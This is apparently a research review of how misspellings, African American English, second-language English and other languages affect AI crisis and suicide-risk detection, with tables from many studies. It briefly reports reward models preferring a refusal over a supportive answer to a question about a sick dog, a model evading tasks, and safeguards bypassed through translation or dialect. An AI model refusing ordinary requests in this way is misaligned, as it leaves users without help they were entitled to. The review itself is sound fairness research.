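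Larger models handle misspellings better. In their survey, Sperduti and Moreo report that every large language model in the studies they reviewed did worse on misspelled text, but that GPT-4 was much more resilient than the others. They found no methods designed specifically to help these models handle misspellings. The improvement seems to have come from general progress, such as more training data.

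The survey also shows that little of this research is about real misspellings. The four main benchmarks for large models all use misspellings generated by the same program, which was designed to fool language models. Two of the benchmarks don't specify the number or types of misspellings they contain. Sperduti and Moreo knew of only one public collection of naturally occurring misspellings for research, about 75,000 examples from Reddit in English, French and Japanese. It was made for translation and doesn't focus on dyslexia.

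GPT-4 dates from 2023, and newer models seem to have little trouble recognising single words. *Social Perceptions of English Spelling Variation on Twitter* (2025) tested whether models, including GPT-5, could give the standard spelling of unconventionally spelled words from Twitter. Most models got every word right, and only Gemma 2 2B, a very small model, scored below 90%.

That is strong evidence that a large chatbot can decode a misspelling when asked, but weaker evidence about how it judges the seriousness of a message with a misspelled word in the middle of a conversation. The Twitter study was mainly about how formal or careful a spelling makes its writer seem, and some models' ratings resembled people's. A chatbot might therefore read "hoaplis" correctly but take the message for a casual remark. Nobody seems to have tested this for crisis messages, though typos can change the medical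 advice models give.

If large models read misspellings well but only some small ones do, the classifier in a system like Anthropic's is more likely to miss a crisis than the chatbot is. A dyslexic user might get a caring reply but no crisis banner. An app that uses a small open-weight model for both detection and replies would have no large model to catch what the classifier missed.

### Low-literacy and dictated messages

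Low-literacy messages, such as "im so tird i cant do it no more no body wil mis me", combine misspelling with brevity and missing punctuation. The evidence on such messages is indirect, because studies test these features one at a time.

Short messages and texting shorthand need not cause a crisis filter to miss many crises. When Nelson and colleagues tested Verily's filter, half of the messages had 12 words or fewer, and the filter missed only nine crises. About 43% of the crisis messages, or roughly 386, contained shorthand such as "u" and "bc". Even if all nine misses were among these, the filter would have missed only about 2.3% of them.

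But most of those crisis messages stated the risk outright. A short message is easy to classify if it says "I want to kill myself", but much harder if it says "im so tird", which could be about sleep. A fluent writer might go on to explain, while someone who finds writing difficult may stop there.

Short messages also give a model less context for working out misspelled words. Kaplan and colleagues normally showed Llama 2 the 100 tokens before each word. Without this context, the model recovered slightly fewer words.

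Missing punctuation probably matters less. When Ganesh and colleagues removed all punctuation from the voice-assistant requests, no model's accuracy changed by more than two percentage points. Converting the text to lower case had no effect on any model, perhaps because the requests were already in lower case. The requests averaged about seven words, so they didn't need much punctuation. The result may not apply to a long, unpunctuated account of a bad week, where it can be hard to tell which words belong together.

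Dictation removes ordinary misspellings, but speech-recognition software normally outputs dictionary words, so its mistakes are usually real-word errors. For example, "I can't go on" might become "I can go on". Price and Wu's results for homophones are the closest guide to how much harm such errors do, and homophones were among the most damaging errors they tested. The errors that remain after dictation may therefore be harder to detect.

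### Self-harm detection in misspelled hospital notes

Researchers have tested self-harm detection on one kind of text that is full of misspellings: the notes that emergency staff write when a patient arrives. Staff write them in a hurry, with many abbreviations and non-standard grammar. Chen, Conway and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Self-Harm Prediction Models Struggle to Generalise?*, studied a word-counting model trained on notes from a large hospital in Melbourne. When they applied it to a regional hospital in the same Australian state, its score fell from 0.85 to 0.78. (The score combines how many self-harm cases a model finds with how many of its alarms are correct, and a perfect model would get 1.)

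The two hospitals' notes covered similar themes, mostly overdoses and self-inflicted injuries, but used different words. Some misspellings, such as "paracetomol", helped identify self-harm at one hospital but not at the other. So a word-counting model can learn a misspelling if enough people make it, but not if a dyslexic writer spells "hopeless" in a way that nobody else does, or in two different ways in the same message.

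Spelling was only one possible reason for the drop. The hospitals served different populations, and only the one in Melbourne had an emergency mental health team. Staff also wrote the notes, describing patients' self-harm in medical terms. Chen and colleagues suggest that modern language models might handle differences in wording better, but they did not test any.

For chatbots, a bigger worry may be that misspellings, like the unusual phrasing of second-language writers, turn plain statements into hints. *SAFE-Teen* (2026), a test using simulated conversations with teenagers, found that chatbots failed to respond to indirect signs of suicide risk 52% of the time, even with instructions written for teenage users. "I feel hopeless" is fairly direct, but "I feel hope less" is closer to a hint, as is a sentence in which the model can't read the most important word. If models treat such messages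 like other hints, they will miss crises more often in people who misspell.

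## Dialect, chiefly African American English

Dialect can cause a crisis classifier to flag a harmless message because it resembles text the classifier was trained to treat as dangerous, or to miss a real crisis because the message lacks the wording it was trained to detect. Researchers have documented false flags better than misses, mostly in abusive-language filters and for African American English (AAE). In crisis detection, though, misses are probably the more serious risk for AAE speakers, especially when someone hints at suicidal thoughts without stating them.

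Two searches of computer-science preprints found no test of crisis detection on dialect, so the evidence is indirect. It comes from research on emotion recognition and depression, some of which compares people by race. Race is a poor stand-in for dialect, since many Black Americans don't write in African American English and some people who do aren't Black.

### How one classifier can make both errors

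A tweet from 2013 reads "Bored af den my phone finna die!!!" In AAE, "finna" (from "fixing to") means "about to", and "den" is "then". The writer's phone battery is running out. A classifier trained on few examples of "finna" may give most of the weight to "die", which was common in the crisis messages it was trained on, and flag the tweet.

The training data for a standard English classifier probably contains many versions of "nobody would miss me", but few with the grammar of the earlier example, "I be feeling like ain't nobody gon miss me". If the message scores lower as a result, it may fall below the threshold. Most of its words are common and correctly spelled, so a spell-checker wouldn't help.

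*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) argues that false flags and misses have the same cause, because classifiers sort messages by how they look rather than what they do. If so, moving the threshold only trades one error for the other. The shared cause is still partly conjecture, because most evidence of false flags concerns dialects of English, while most evidence of misses concerns languages with little training data.

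### Language identifiers and toxicity filters

Some early software didn't recognise AAE as English. In *Racial Disparity in Natural Language Processing*, Blodgett and O'Connor (2017) tested four tools that identify a text's language on 20,000 tweets, half with wording typical of Black neighbourhoods and half with wording typical of White ones. Nearly all the tweets were in English. The table shows how often each tool recognised the shortest tweets as English, and how the gap between the two groups changed in longer ones.

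| Tool | AAE-like tweets, up to 5 words | White-aligned tweets, up to 5 words | Gap (points) | Gap at 11 to 15 words (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| langid.py | 68.0% | 70.8% | 2.8 | 5.0 |
| IBM Watson | 62.8% | 77.9% | 15.1 | 2.6 |
| Microsoft Azure | 87.6% | 94.2% | 6.6 | 0.3 |
| Twitter | 54.0% | 73.7% | 19.7 | 0.3 |

One of the tools, langid.py, classified the tweet about the dying phone as Danish with more than 99.9% confidence. For three of the four tools, the gap was widest in the shortest tweets, and about 42% of the AAE-like tweets in the full collection had five words or fewer. A crisis system that read only tweets labeled as English by Twitter's tool would have skipped 46% of the shortest AAE-like tweets, compared with 26% of other tweets of that length.

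These tools are old, and a large language model doesn't need a separate step to identify the language. The error could still matter when developers build training data, because they often discard text that software labels as non-English. Quality and toxicity filters also remove AAE. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) cites an estimate that AAE makes up 0.007% to 0.18% of documents in major training datasets.

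Sabadin and colleagues summarise two 2019 studies of toxicity filters. In one, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber trained a classifier on each of five collections of tweets that people had labelled for hate speech or abuse. All five classifiers predicted that tweets in African American English were abusive at substantially higher rates than tweets in standard American English. Because the pattern appeared in all five datasets, a flaw in any one of them is unlikely to explain it.

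A higher rate of flags doesn't prove bias on its own, because the AAE tweets might have contained more abuse. Sap and colleagues (2019) found that AAE wording was correlated with toxicity labels in widely used datasets, and that models trained on this data were up to twice as likely to label AAE tweets offensive. They then told some annotators which dialect a tweet was probably written in, and those annotators were significantly less likely to label it offensive. Since the tweet's text hadn't changed, at least part of the problem was how people had read it.

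In a 2022 study, Sap and colleagues found that annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate AAE as toxic.

Crisis classifiers also learn from labels. If annotators take a sincere AAE message for a joke or a complaint, the classifier will learn to make the same mistake. The mistake will then be scored as correct in any test labeled by the same annotators.

Classifiers can learn that an alarming word is harmless if they see enough examples. HateCheck, a 2021 test of hate-speech filters, includes harmless sentences that contain swear words and others in which people use a slur about their own group. The four models tested classified the swearing almost perfectly but got only about 18% to 40% of the reclaimed slurs right. Swearing for emphasis is common online, whereas friendly uses of a slur are rarer in training data. By the same logic, a current model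 has probably learned that "I'm dead" often means laughter, but it may not have learned less common expressions used only within one community.

### Newer models

Language models have replaced many of these classifiers, but they still handle AAE less well in several tests. None of the tests below covers guard models. Sabadin and colleagues tested two, but on different languages, not AAE.

One possible source of trouble is the reward model, which scores a chatbot's replies during training so that the chatbot learns to produce the kind people prefer. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, gave 17 reward models 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse reply. They then used a program to rewrite the prompts and replies in AAE. Every model became less accurate at picking the better reply, by 4 percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for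 12 of the 17.

In one example, the user asks where to have a sick dog put down. When the replies were in standard English, the model preferred one that offered emotional support and suggested talking to a vet. When the question stayed the same but the replies were reworded in African American English, it preferred "Sorry, but I can't assist with that."

Some of the drop may be a reaction to odd phrasing, because AAE-speaking students had rated the output of one of the rewriting tools at only about 3 out of 5 for naturalness. When Mire and colleagues used 2,365 pairs of human-written texts, the results were mixed, with slightly more models preferring the AAE version than the standard one. That experiment measured only which dialect a model preferred, so it doesn't show whether models judge replies equally well in real AAE. Chatbots also tend to answer AAE in standard English, so a test with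 AAE in both the prompt and the reply is somewhat artificial.

*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) bears more directly on the wording of distress. Six open-weight models, all larger than the small ones a company might use as a classifier, tended to continue AAE text in standard English. The strongest trigger was negative concord, the use of two or more negatives for a single negation, as in "ain't nobody". The invented crisis message above contains this construction. The result suggests that AAE is less familiar to these models, not that they misread it, because a model can understand a sentence and still continue it in another dialect.

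Evidence on dialects outside the United States is thinner. Mire and colleagues cite work by Fleisig and colleagues (2024) in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 performed worse on other dialects of English. Haq and Saldías asked two small open-weight models to complete about 2,200 sentence openings on gender, race, religion and politics, with the instruction written in AAE, standard English or Singlish, the everyday English of Singapore. Google's Gemma 3 12B evaded the task, for example by asking for the full prompt, 116 times with the AAE instruction, 95 times with the standard English instruction and 16 times with the Singlish instruction. The other model, Qwen3-VL-8B, never refused.

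Haq and Saldías conclude that dialect works like a "jailbreak" that lowers refusals, but their main comparison is with prompts in which the user states their race. Compared with plain standard English, the AAE instruction led to slightly more evasions. Only one line of each prompt was in dialect (the AAE line begins "Yo, I'ma need some help wif this"), and the researchers drafted it with the help of a language model instead of recruiting native speakers. Because they tested only one instruction per dialect, the differences could come from its particular wording.

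### Misread emotions

A crisis classifier has to recognise despair, so errors in reading emotion are more relevant than errors in spotting abuse. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (Dorn, Chance and colleagues, 2025) tested emotion recognition on 875 tweets from Los Angeles, about half with many AAE features. Black annotators who speak AAE labelled the emotions in the tweets with many AAE features, and annotators from all backgrounds labelled the rest.

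The four most accurate models falsely detected anger more than twice as often in the AAE tweets as in the others. SpanEmo, a popular emotion classifier, detected anger in 60% of the AAE tweets that weren't angry, compared with 25% of the other tweets that weren't angry. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini had a lower error rate overall, but it falsely detected anger 2.8 times as often in AAE tweets. The four models also missed sadness more often in AAE tweets, about three times as often for SpanEmo and roughly 1.3 to 1.5 times as often for the other three.

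The anger result is more convincing than the sadness result because of who labelled the tweets. Only AAE speakers labelled the AAE tweets, and they generally found more emotion in tweets than the other annotators did. The AAE tweets may therefore have had more sadness labels for a model to miss, even if the model handled both dialects equally well. For anger, the same tendency should have made false alarms rarer on AAE tweets, because more of them were labelled angry, but the models still produced far more false alarms on those tweets.

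Swearing seems to explain part of it. The labels given by the models and by annotators who don't speak AAE depended more on profanity than the labels given by AAE speakers did. A model could therefore label a message as angry because the writer swears while describing how hopeless they feel.

The evidence closest to crisis detection comes from real crisis conversations. Gong, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *EMPATH*, studied 2,478 grief conversations between Crisis Text Line volunteers and people who identified themselves as Black. They used Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, to give each message one of 37 emotion labels. One person wrote in AAE that they felt very alone, were hiding it from their children, and had hardly anyone who understood except their son. The model labelled the message "hopeful" because the son understood.

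This kind of mistake could hide a crisis, because the model labeled a statement of loneliness as a good sign. Gong and colleagues warn that the model's labels are probably unreliable for AAE, but they give no error rate, so most of the evidence is a single example. A larger model might well have interpreted the message correctly. The researchers chose a small one because the conversations were too sensitive to send to an outside company, and a crisis service with the same concern might do the same.

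Strong dialect was also rare in these conversations. Software that estimates dialect classed about 6% of the texts as more likely AAE than anything else, and fewer than 1% as AAE with more than 80% confidence. So most Black users' crisis messages may contain little that would cause a model to make errors. But for someone who writes mostly in AAE, those errors could recur in message after message.

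According to Mire and colleagues, some AAE speakers said in interviews that they switch to more standard English to get better results from language technology, and that they find this frustrating. Someone in acute distress may not have the energy to switch.

### Depression and race

In *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race* (2024), Rai, Stade and colleagues tested whether well-known signs of depression in text work equally well for Black and White Americans. They recruited 868 Facebook users, half Black and half White, matched on age and gender. Participants shared their status updates and filled in the PHQ-9, a standard questionnaire for depression severity.

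The researchers trained one model on posts by White participants and another on a similar amount of text by Black participants. The table shows the correlation between each model's predictions and people's questionnaire scores, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

| Model trained on | Tested on White participants | Tested on Black participants |
|---|---|---|
| White participants' posts | 0.392 | 0.132 |
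| Black participants' posts | 0.204 | 0.126 |

The model trained on White participants accounted for about 15% of the variation in depression among White participants and less than 2% among Black participants (these shares are the squared correlations). Even 15% is too low for diagnosing anyone. Training on Black participants' own posts didn't help, so who was in the training data doesn't fully explain the gap. A second set of models, which used BERT, showed the same pattern with slightly lower numbers.

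Saltz and Leibowicz's list of suicide risk signs includes some of those that failed. White participants used "I", "me" and "my" more often when they were more depressed. Black participants used these words more than White participants overall, but their use did not rise with depression. A classifier that counts "I" as a warning sign could therefore score Black users too high when they are well, and the word would not help it detect when they are unwell. Language about worthlessness, despair and not belonging also rose with depression only among White participants.

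Rai and colleagues suggest that depression may not show in the language of Black Americans, or that it shows in ways they didn't measure. De Freitas (2024), in *Do “Black individuals” really display no linguistic markers of depression?*, suggests instead that people who expect prejudice may share their feelings in private rather than in public Facebook posts. De Freitas also notes that posts come with little context, and that BERT was trained on books and Wikipedia, while newer models were trained on far more everyday writing.

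This objection matters greatly for chatbots, because a conversation with one feels private and a user who wants help has a reason to be direct. We therefore can't use the correlations in the table to estimate how much worse a chatbot would do with Black users. The correlations do show that a sign of distress can work well in one group and fail in another, even when everyone writes in English, so a developer can't assume that signs from the clinical literature apply equally to all users.

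### Missed cases in health records

Hospital research has also found more misses among Black patients. Josselyn, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating model generalizability for suicide attempt risk prediction*, used records of 755,322 visits to a Massachusetts health system to predict which patients would attempt suicide within 90 days. Only 1,141 visits (0.15%) came before an attempt. Sensitivity was lower for Black patients than for White patients, and lower for Hispanic patients than for others. In some tests, the models identified none of the Black patients who went on to attempt suicide.

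The test data included too few Black patients with a suicide attempt to show how large the gap is. There was one in primary care and twelve in mental-health care. With one patient, measured sensitivity can only be 0% or 100%. If a model caught nine of the twelve, its measured sensitivity would be 75%, but its true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from about 43% to 95%. Hispanic patients made about 12% of the visits, compared with 4% for Black patients, so the comparison for Hispanic patients is probably more reliable.

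Dialect can't explain these results, because the models used diagnoses, prescriptions, questionnaire scores and demographic details, but no text. The study still matters for testing, because a health system with three-quarters of a million visits had too few real cases to measure its miss rate for Black patients with any precision. A company that samples ordinary chatbot conversations would face the same shortage.

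A similar gap appears in text written by clinicians. *A fairness framework for natural language processing in substance use disorders* (Zhu, Mitragotri and Tamang, 2026) describes a classifier for detecting opioid misuse in clinical notes that missed 32% of cases among Black patients, nearly twice the rate among White patients. The patients wrote none of the notes, so the difference may come from what clinicians chose to write down.

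### Which error is likelier in a crisis

Telling chatbots that a user is Black doesn't seem to make them less likely to recognise that the user is at risk. *CompAIssionate Other* (Goel, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on more than 1,100 posts about suicidal thoughts or self-harm, adding a sentence such as "I'm Black" or "I'm White" to the start of each post and changing nothing else. The models ranged from recognising the risk about half the time (Phi-4-mini) to almost always (Gemini 3.8 Flash), but within each model, the rate differed by less than 2% between marginalised and majority identities.

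This makes open prejudice an unlikely cause of missed crises, but it doesn't test the effect of dialect, because the posts stayed the same. Models can treat dialect differently from stated race. Haq and Saldías cite work by Hofmann and colleagues in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 described African Americans positively when a text named their race, but judged people negatively when only their use of AAE indicated their race.

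How directly someone writes probably matters most. "I'm finna kill myself" contains the same key words as the standard English version, so a classifier that has learned those words should catch it. Dialect has much more effect on indirect messages. In "ain't nobody gon miss me", the warning depends on grammar that is unfamiliar to the model. The missed sadness in the tweets Dorn and colleagues studied and the "hopeful" label in the Crisis Text Line data both suggest that classifiers miss messages like this.

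False flags will happen too, particularly if a company sets a low threshold and users joke about dying. But the toxicity research doesn't show that a crisis classifier would falsely flag AAE speakers more often, because that research measured how often AAE looks abusive, not suicidal.

Many chatbots check messages for abuse as well as suicide risk, and a false flag from the abuse filter could lead to a missed crisis. If the filter misclassifies a despairing message in AAE as angry, the user may get a warning or a refusal instead of the helpline they needed. The filter behind Claude Fable 5's blank replies seems to have reacted to tone in this way. If abuse filters mislabel AAE as angry as often as the emotion models did, they will interrupt AAE speakers more often than other users.

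## Second-language English, other languages and mixed-language messages

Someone who speaks Spanish at home can write to a chatbot in English, Spanish or a mixture, and crisis detection can fail differently in each case. In English, the words will be familiar from the model's training data, but the phrasing may not be. In Spanish, detection depends heavily on how much Spanish text the model was trained on, and an English-only classifier will recognise almost nothing. A mixture doesn't closely resemble the training data in either language, and if one of the languages uses a non-Latin script, it is often romanised as well.

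Large models detect suicidal thoughts fairly well in several widely spoken languages, while small ones often do badly. Evidence on mixed-language messages is weaker because the crisis studies of Hindi-English text used software to mix the languages. Second-language English is the least studied. Searches of computer-science preprints found no test of self-harm detection in second-language English, although more people speak English as a second language than as a first.

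### English written by second-language writers

Phrases carried over word for word from a first language can hide distress, or suggest distress that isn't there:

| Original phrase | What it can mean | Literal English | Possible misreading |
|---|---|---|---|
| German: "Ich will nicht mehr" | I don't want to go on | "I want no more" | Turning down an offer |
| French: "J'en ai assez de la vie" | I'm sick of life | "I have enough of the life" | Being content |
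| Spanish: "No puedo más" | I can't take any more | "I can't more" | An unfinished sentence |
| Spanish: "Me muero de vergüenza" | I'm very embarrassed | "I die of shame" | Suicidal despair |

In the French example, "I have had enough of life" is a warning sign, but without "had" it sounds like satisfaction. A large model that has also learned French might recognise the French phrase behind the English, as a bilingual reader would, but a small classifier trained only on English cannot. Many learners know how to write "I want to kill myself", so direct statements are probably detected more reliably than idioms.

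The closest recent evidence is about writing help. Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), whose paper shares the title *Lost in Translation* with Price and Wu's, started from real requests sent to chatbots in Chinese. A language model translated the requests into English at different skill levels. The researchers rated the translations from 1 to 4 on content, organisation, vocabulary, grammar and mechanics (spelling and punctuation). Then 34 open-weight models answered a sample of 5,000 requests, and another model scored the replies out of 5.

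Each extra point on one of these scales was associated with a reply scoring 0.04 to 0.14 points higher. The reply to a request at the bottom of a scale would therefore score 0.12 to 0.42 points lower than the reply to one at the top. For comparison, making the answering model ten times larger raised the score by about 0.21 points.

Content and mechanics affected the quality of replies more than vocabulary or grammar did. In a comparison of requests with similar meanings, those with better grammar got slightly worse replies. If crisis detection works the same way, the odd grammar of "Since long time I have not force for continue" may hinder detection less than what the writer leaves out. Someone who lacks the English to explain their despair may write only "I am very tired", which gives the model as little information as a short low-literacy message does.

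This evidence is limited because a model produced the learner English, the scores agreed only moderately with human ratings (a correlation of 0.55), and a vague request will get a vaguer answer in anyone's English. *Native Design Bias* (Reusens, Borchert and colleagues, 2024) used 124 real people and also found that models answered non-native speakers less well. The answers got worse still when a model identified the user as a non-native speaker or was given that information. *Trans-EnV* (2025) covers 20 varieties of second-language English, but it tests general knowledge and reasoning. None of these studies measured whether a model detects distress.

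One reason for the gap is that there is little suitable data. Collections of learner English, such as the one Zhou and colleagues used to check their ratings, tend to consist of essays, which rarely discuss suicide. Crisis datasets rarely record the writer's first language. A developer could begin to fill the gap by asking second-language speakers to rewrite existing test messages in their own English.

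### Messages wholly in another language

A model trained on little text in a language usually handles that language less well, and crisis messages are scarce even in languages with plenty of other text. Researchers often fill the gap by translating. In *The First Multilingual Model For The Detection of Suicide Texts*, Zevallos, Schoene and Ortega (2025) built a detector for Spanish, English, German, Catalan, Portuguese and Italian by using software to translate one set of Spanish tweets into the other five languages. The best model had an F1 score above 85%. (F1 combines sensitivity with the share of flags that are correct, and a perfect score is 100%, or 1.) That is a good result on translated Spanish tweets, but it doesn't show how well the model would handle what Germans or Italians write themselves.

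Translated data can miss the phrases people use. *Lexicography Saves Lives (LSL)* (2024) gives the example of "my suicide letter", which software translated into German as "Mein Selbstmordbrief", although the usual German word is "Abschiedsbrief" (farewell letter). A list of warning phrases translated from English would then contain the unusual word but lack the common one, as well as any expression that has no English counterpart.

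Culture affects wording too. Loveys, Torrez and colleagues, in *Cross-cultural differences in language markers of depression online*, analysed the writing of 1,593 people with self-reported depression on a peer-support site and concluded that people express depression differently across cultures. *EMPATH: A Multilingual Auditor-Judge Benchmark* (2026, separate from Gong and colleagues' study of grief conversations) makes a similar point about Mexican Spanish, whose idioms and indirect signs of distress differ materially from those in English. These differences can lower accuracy. Abdelkadir, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse Perspectives, Divergent Models*, collected tweets by depressed users in seven countries and found that models trained on standard datasets did worse on users in the Global South than on those in the Global North.

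*Large Language Models for Mental Health* (Raihan, Puspo and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest test of language models on this problem. The test covers eight public datasets in six languages, four labelled for suicidal thoughts and four for depression. Almost all the text is from social media. Seven models classified each post, first in its original wording and then after software had translated it into English and back. The table shows F1 scores for three of the models when prompted to consider the emotions in the post and reason step by step.

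| Dataset | GPT-4o, original → translated | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, original → translated | Ministral 8B, original → translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal thoughts, Portuguese | 0.94 → 0.87 | 0.95 → 0.89 | 0.51 → 0.33 |
| Suicidal thoughts, Thai | 0.91 → 0.84 | 0.95 → 0.89 | 0.47 → 0.29 |
| Suicidal thoughts, Arabic | 0.89 → 0.82 | 0.91 → 0.85 | 0.47 → 0.29 |
| Suicidal thoughts, Spanish | 0.84 → 0.77 | 0.79 → 0.73 | 0.21 → 0.03 |
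| Depression, Arabic | 0.95 → 0.88 | 0.95 → 0.89 | 0.50 → 0.32 |
| Depression, Russian | 0.87 → 0.80 | 0.85 → 0.79 | 0.44 → 0.35 |
| Depression, Bengali | 0.86 → 0.79 | 0.91 → 0.85 | 0.43 → 0.29 |
| Depression, Thai | 0.85 → 0.78 | 0.80 → 0.74 | 0.40 → 0.22 |

GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet date from 2024, so current chatbots probably do better. Ministral 8B, a small open-weight model, did badly in every language. There was no English dataset, so the table can't show whether the models do worse in these languages than in English. A low score for Spanish may reflect the dataset rather than how well the models understand Spanish, because quality varies between datasets and the Spanish one was the smallest, with 1,068 posts.

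The translated scores need more caution. GPT-4o's score fell by exactly 0.07 on all eight datasets and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's by exactly 0.06, though losses would normally vary somewhat between datasets. Raihan and colleagues conclude that the loss depends on how well each language translates, but in these figures scores fell no more for Spanish, which translated worst by their own measures, than for Portuguese, which translated best. Someone should repeat the experiment before a developer relies on the size of the loss.

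A comparison that does include English shows a similar divide between large and small models. Xu and Abdullah (2026), in *Creating Multilingual Mental Health Dialogue Datasets*, had a language model play 12 patients with different levels of depression. A simulated therapist interviewed each patient in English, Mandarin, Hindi and Bengali. Five models then read the interviews two patients at a time and chose the more depressed one. This is how often they were right, leaving out ties:

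| Model | English | Mandarin | Hindi | Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 95% | 86% | 88% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 94% | 85% | 83% | 91% |
| Qwen3-8B | 89% | 80% | 73% | 71% |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 98% | 85% | 67% | 63% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84% | 76% | 65% | 45% |

DeepSeek-R1-8B was the best of the five models in English but second worst in Bengali, where Llama 3.1 8B did worse than a coin toss. English results would therefore have been a poor guide to choosing a model for Bengali. The simulated patients may have expressed their symptoms less clearly outside English, which would lower every model's score. But GPT-4o-mini was right 92% of the time in Bengali, so most of the information was there and the small models missed it.

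Chatbot safeguards are also weaker in languages with little training data when people deliberately use translation to get around them, according to MultiLingual's *New Welo Data Research Finds LLM Safety Does Not Reliably Transfer*.

### Arabic helpline calls

*Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls* (Ma, El Hachem and colleagues, 2026) is based on 383 calls to Lebanon's national suicide-prevention helpline. Such calls resemble a conversation with someone in crisis much more closely than social media posts do. Callers spoke Levantine Arabic, which differs from the standard Arabic of news and books. To protect callers, speech-recognition software transcribed the recordings at the helpline and another program removed names before the researchers saw the text.

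Operators had filled in a standard suicide-risk questionnaire during each call, and the researchers turned the answers into two yes-or-no labels, which could both apply to the same call. A call was "at-risk" if the caller wished to be dead or had general suicidal thoughts, and "high-risk" if the caller had thought about a method, had some intention to act or had a plan.

Ma and colleagues also translated every transcript into English. They fine-tuned (further trained) 11 models on about 80% of the calls and tested them on the rest. The table shows their two main models. AceGPT specialises in Arabic and Llama 3.3 is general-purpose, and both are the 70-billion-parameter versions.

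| Model and text | At-risk calls caught (of 39) | At-risk false alarms (of 36) | High-risk calls caught (of 18) | High-risk false alarms (of 42) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AceGPT, Arabic, before fine-tuning | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AceGPT, Arabic, after fine-tuning | 29 | 10 | 12 | 3 |
| Llama 3.3, English, before fine-tuning | 15 | 8 | 11 | 6 |
| Llama 3.3, English, after fine-tuning | 30 | 9 | 16 | 6 |

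Before fine-tuning, the Arabic-specialist model detected none of the high-risk calls. These are older models, and a current one would probably detect more of the calls without fine-tuning. Still, a developer can't assume that a model that can converse in Arabic will also detect a crisis in Arabic.

After fine-tuning, the best models were better at separating high-risk calls from the rest than at separating at-risk calls, even though high-risk calls were rarer. Ma and colleagues suggest that people talk about a method or a plan directly, while a wish to be dead sounds much like the general distress many callers express. This fits the evidence on dialect and spelling, where indirect messages also seem harder to detect.

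Accuracy scores didn't show how badly some of the models failed. MARBERT, an Arabic model, flagged all 75 calls in the at-risk test, which would have sent every caller to a supervisor. Only 39 of the calls were at risk, so its accuracy was 52%. AceGPT before fine-tuning had an accuracy of 55% on the same calls, but caught only five of the 39.

A classifier that always gives the same answer is right as often as that answer is true. Flagging everyone would be 90% accurate on a test set in which 90% of messages were crisis messages. Flagging no one was 70% accurate on the high-risk calls, because 70% of them were negative. It would be 99.9% accurate on ordinary chatbot messages if one in 1,000 showed a real crisis.

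Averaging the F1 scores for positive and negative calls, as Ma and colleagues did, helps but doesn't remove the problem. MARBERT scored 68% on positive calls and zero on negative ones, an average of 34%. A small model that flagged none of the high-risk calls had a higher average, 41%, because it scored 82% on negative calls and zero on positive ones. Sensitivity makes the difference clear, at 100% for MARBERT and 0% for the small model.

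### What survived translation into English

Ma and colleagues conclude cautiously that translating the calls into English did not reduce the best performance. Their detailed results are more favourable to translation than that. They fine-tuned five large language models on both versions, and this is how many of the 18 high-risk calls each one caught:

| Model | Arabic transcripts | English translations |
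|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 5 | 9 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 8 | 13 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 10 | 16 |
| AceGPT, 8 billion | 6 | 14 |
| AceGPT, 70 billion | 12 | 12 |

Four of the five models, including the smaller of the two Arabic specialists, caught more calls when they were translated into English than in the original Arabic. All five caught more of the at-risk calls in English. The models were trained on far more English than Arabic, which may outweigh what is lost in translation.

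But all the comparisons use the same few calls, so they aren't five independent confirmations. A model can also reach higher sensitivity by flagging calls more readily, and Llama's English version raised six false alarms on high-risk calls, against three for AceGPT's Arabic version. The test also left out the worst translation failures, which a live service would have to handle. Of 438 transcripts, 29 came out garbled or incomplete in English, and the researchers removed those calls from both versions.

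Helpline calls may also be easier to classify than chatbot messages. The typical transcript had 732 words in Arabic, and operators ask callers directly about suicide. The questionnaire skips some questions depending on earlier answers, so the operator's questions alone may give a model a clue. A chatbot often gets only one short message, with no operator questions.

This result need not contradict the losses that Raihan and colleagues report, because the two experiments measured different things. In the eight-dataset test, software translated each post into another language and back, and the model read the damaged text. The helpline transcripts were translated once, into the language in which the models work best. *Language-Agnostic Suicidal Risk Detection Using Large Language Models* (2025) describes a method closer to the helpline one. The method extracts signs of suicide risk from transcripts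 of Chinese speech and keeps them in both Chinese and English, so that developers can train a model in either language.

### Idioms of distress in Indian languages

An idiom of distress is a customary way to express suffering without naming an emotion or illness. In Bengali, for example, a person in a foul mood may say that their temper is hot. *Lost without translation* (Shivaprakash, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025) presents 247 phrases in 11 languages spoken in India. Most came from mental-health professionals who described how patients answer a question about their mood. Each phrase expresses one of four states: depression, a normal mood, euphoric mania or dysphoric mania, in which a person is agitated and irritable.

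The researchers used models that turn a phrase into a list of numbers, called an embedding, meant to represent its meaning. Software then sorted the embeddings into four groups by similarity. If a model captured mood, each group would contain mainly phrases for one state. A score of 0 means the groups matched the states no better than chance, and 1 means they matched perfectly.

| Version of the phrases | Score |
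|---|---|
| Original language, native script | 0.002 |
| Original language, Latin letters | 0.003 |
| English, by an Indian translation service | 0.114 |
| English, by Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.601 |
| English, by bilingual psychiatrists | 0.616 |
| Psychiatrists' English, then translated into Chinese | 0.671 |

In native script, the groups matched the right mood for 31% of phrases, compared with 30% if every phrase had been labelled "depression". With the psychiatrists' English translations, they matched it for 81%. Translation quality made a large difference, since the Indian service recovered much less of the meaning than Gemini did, although it was built for these languages.

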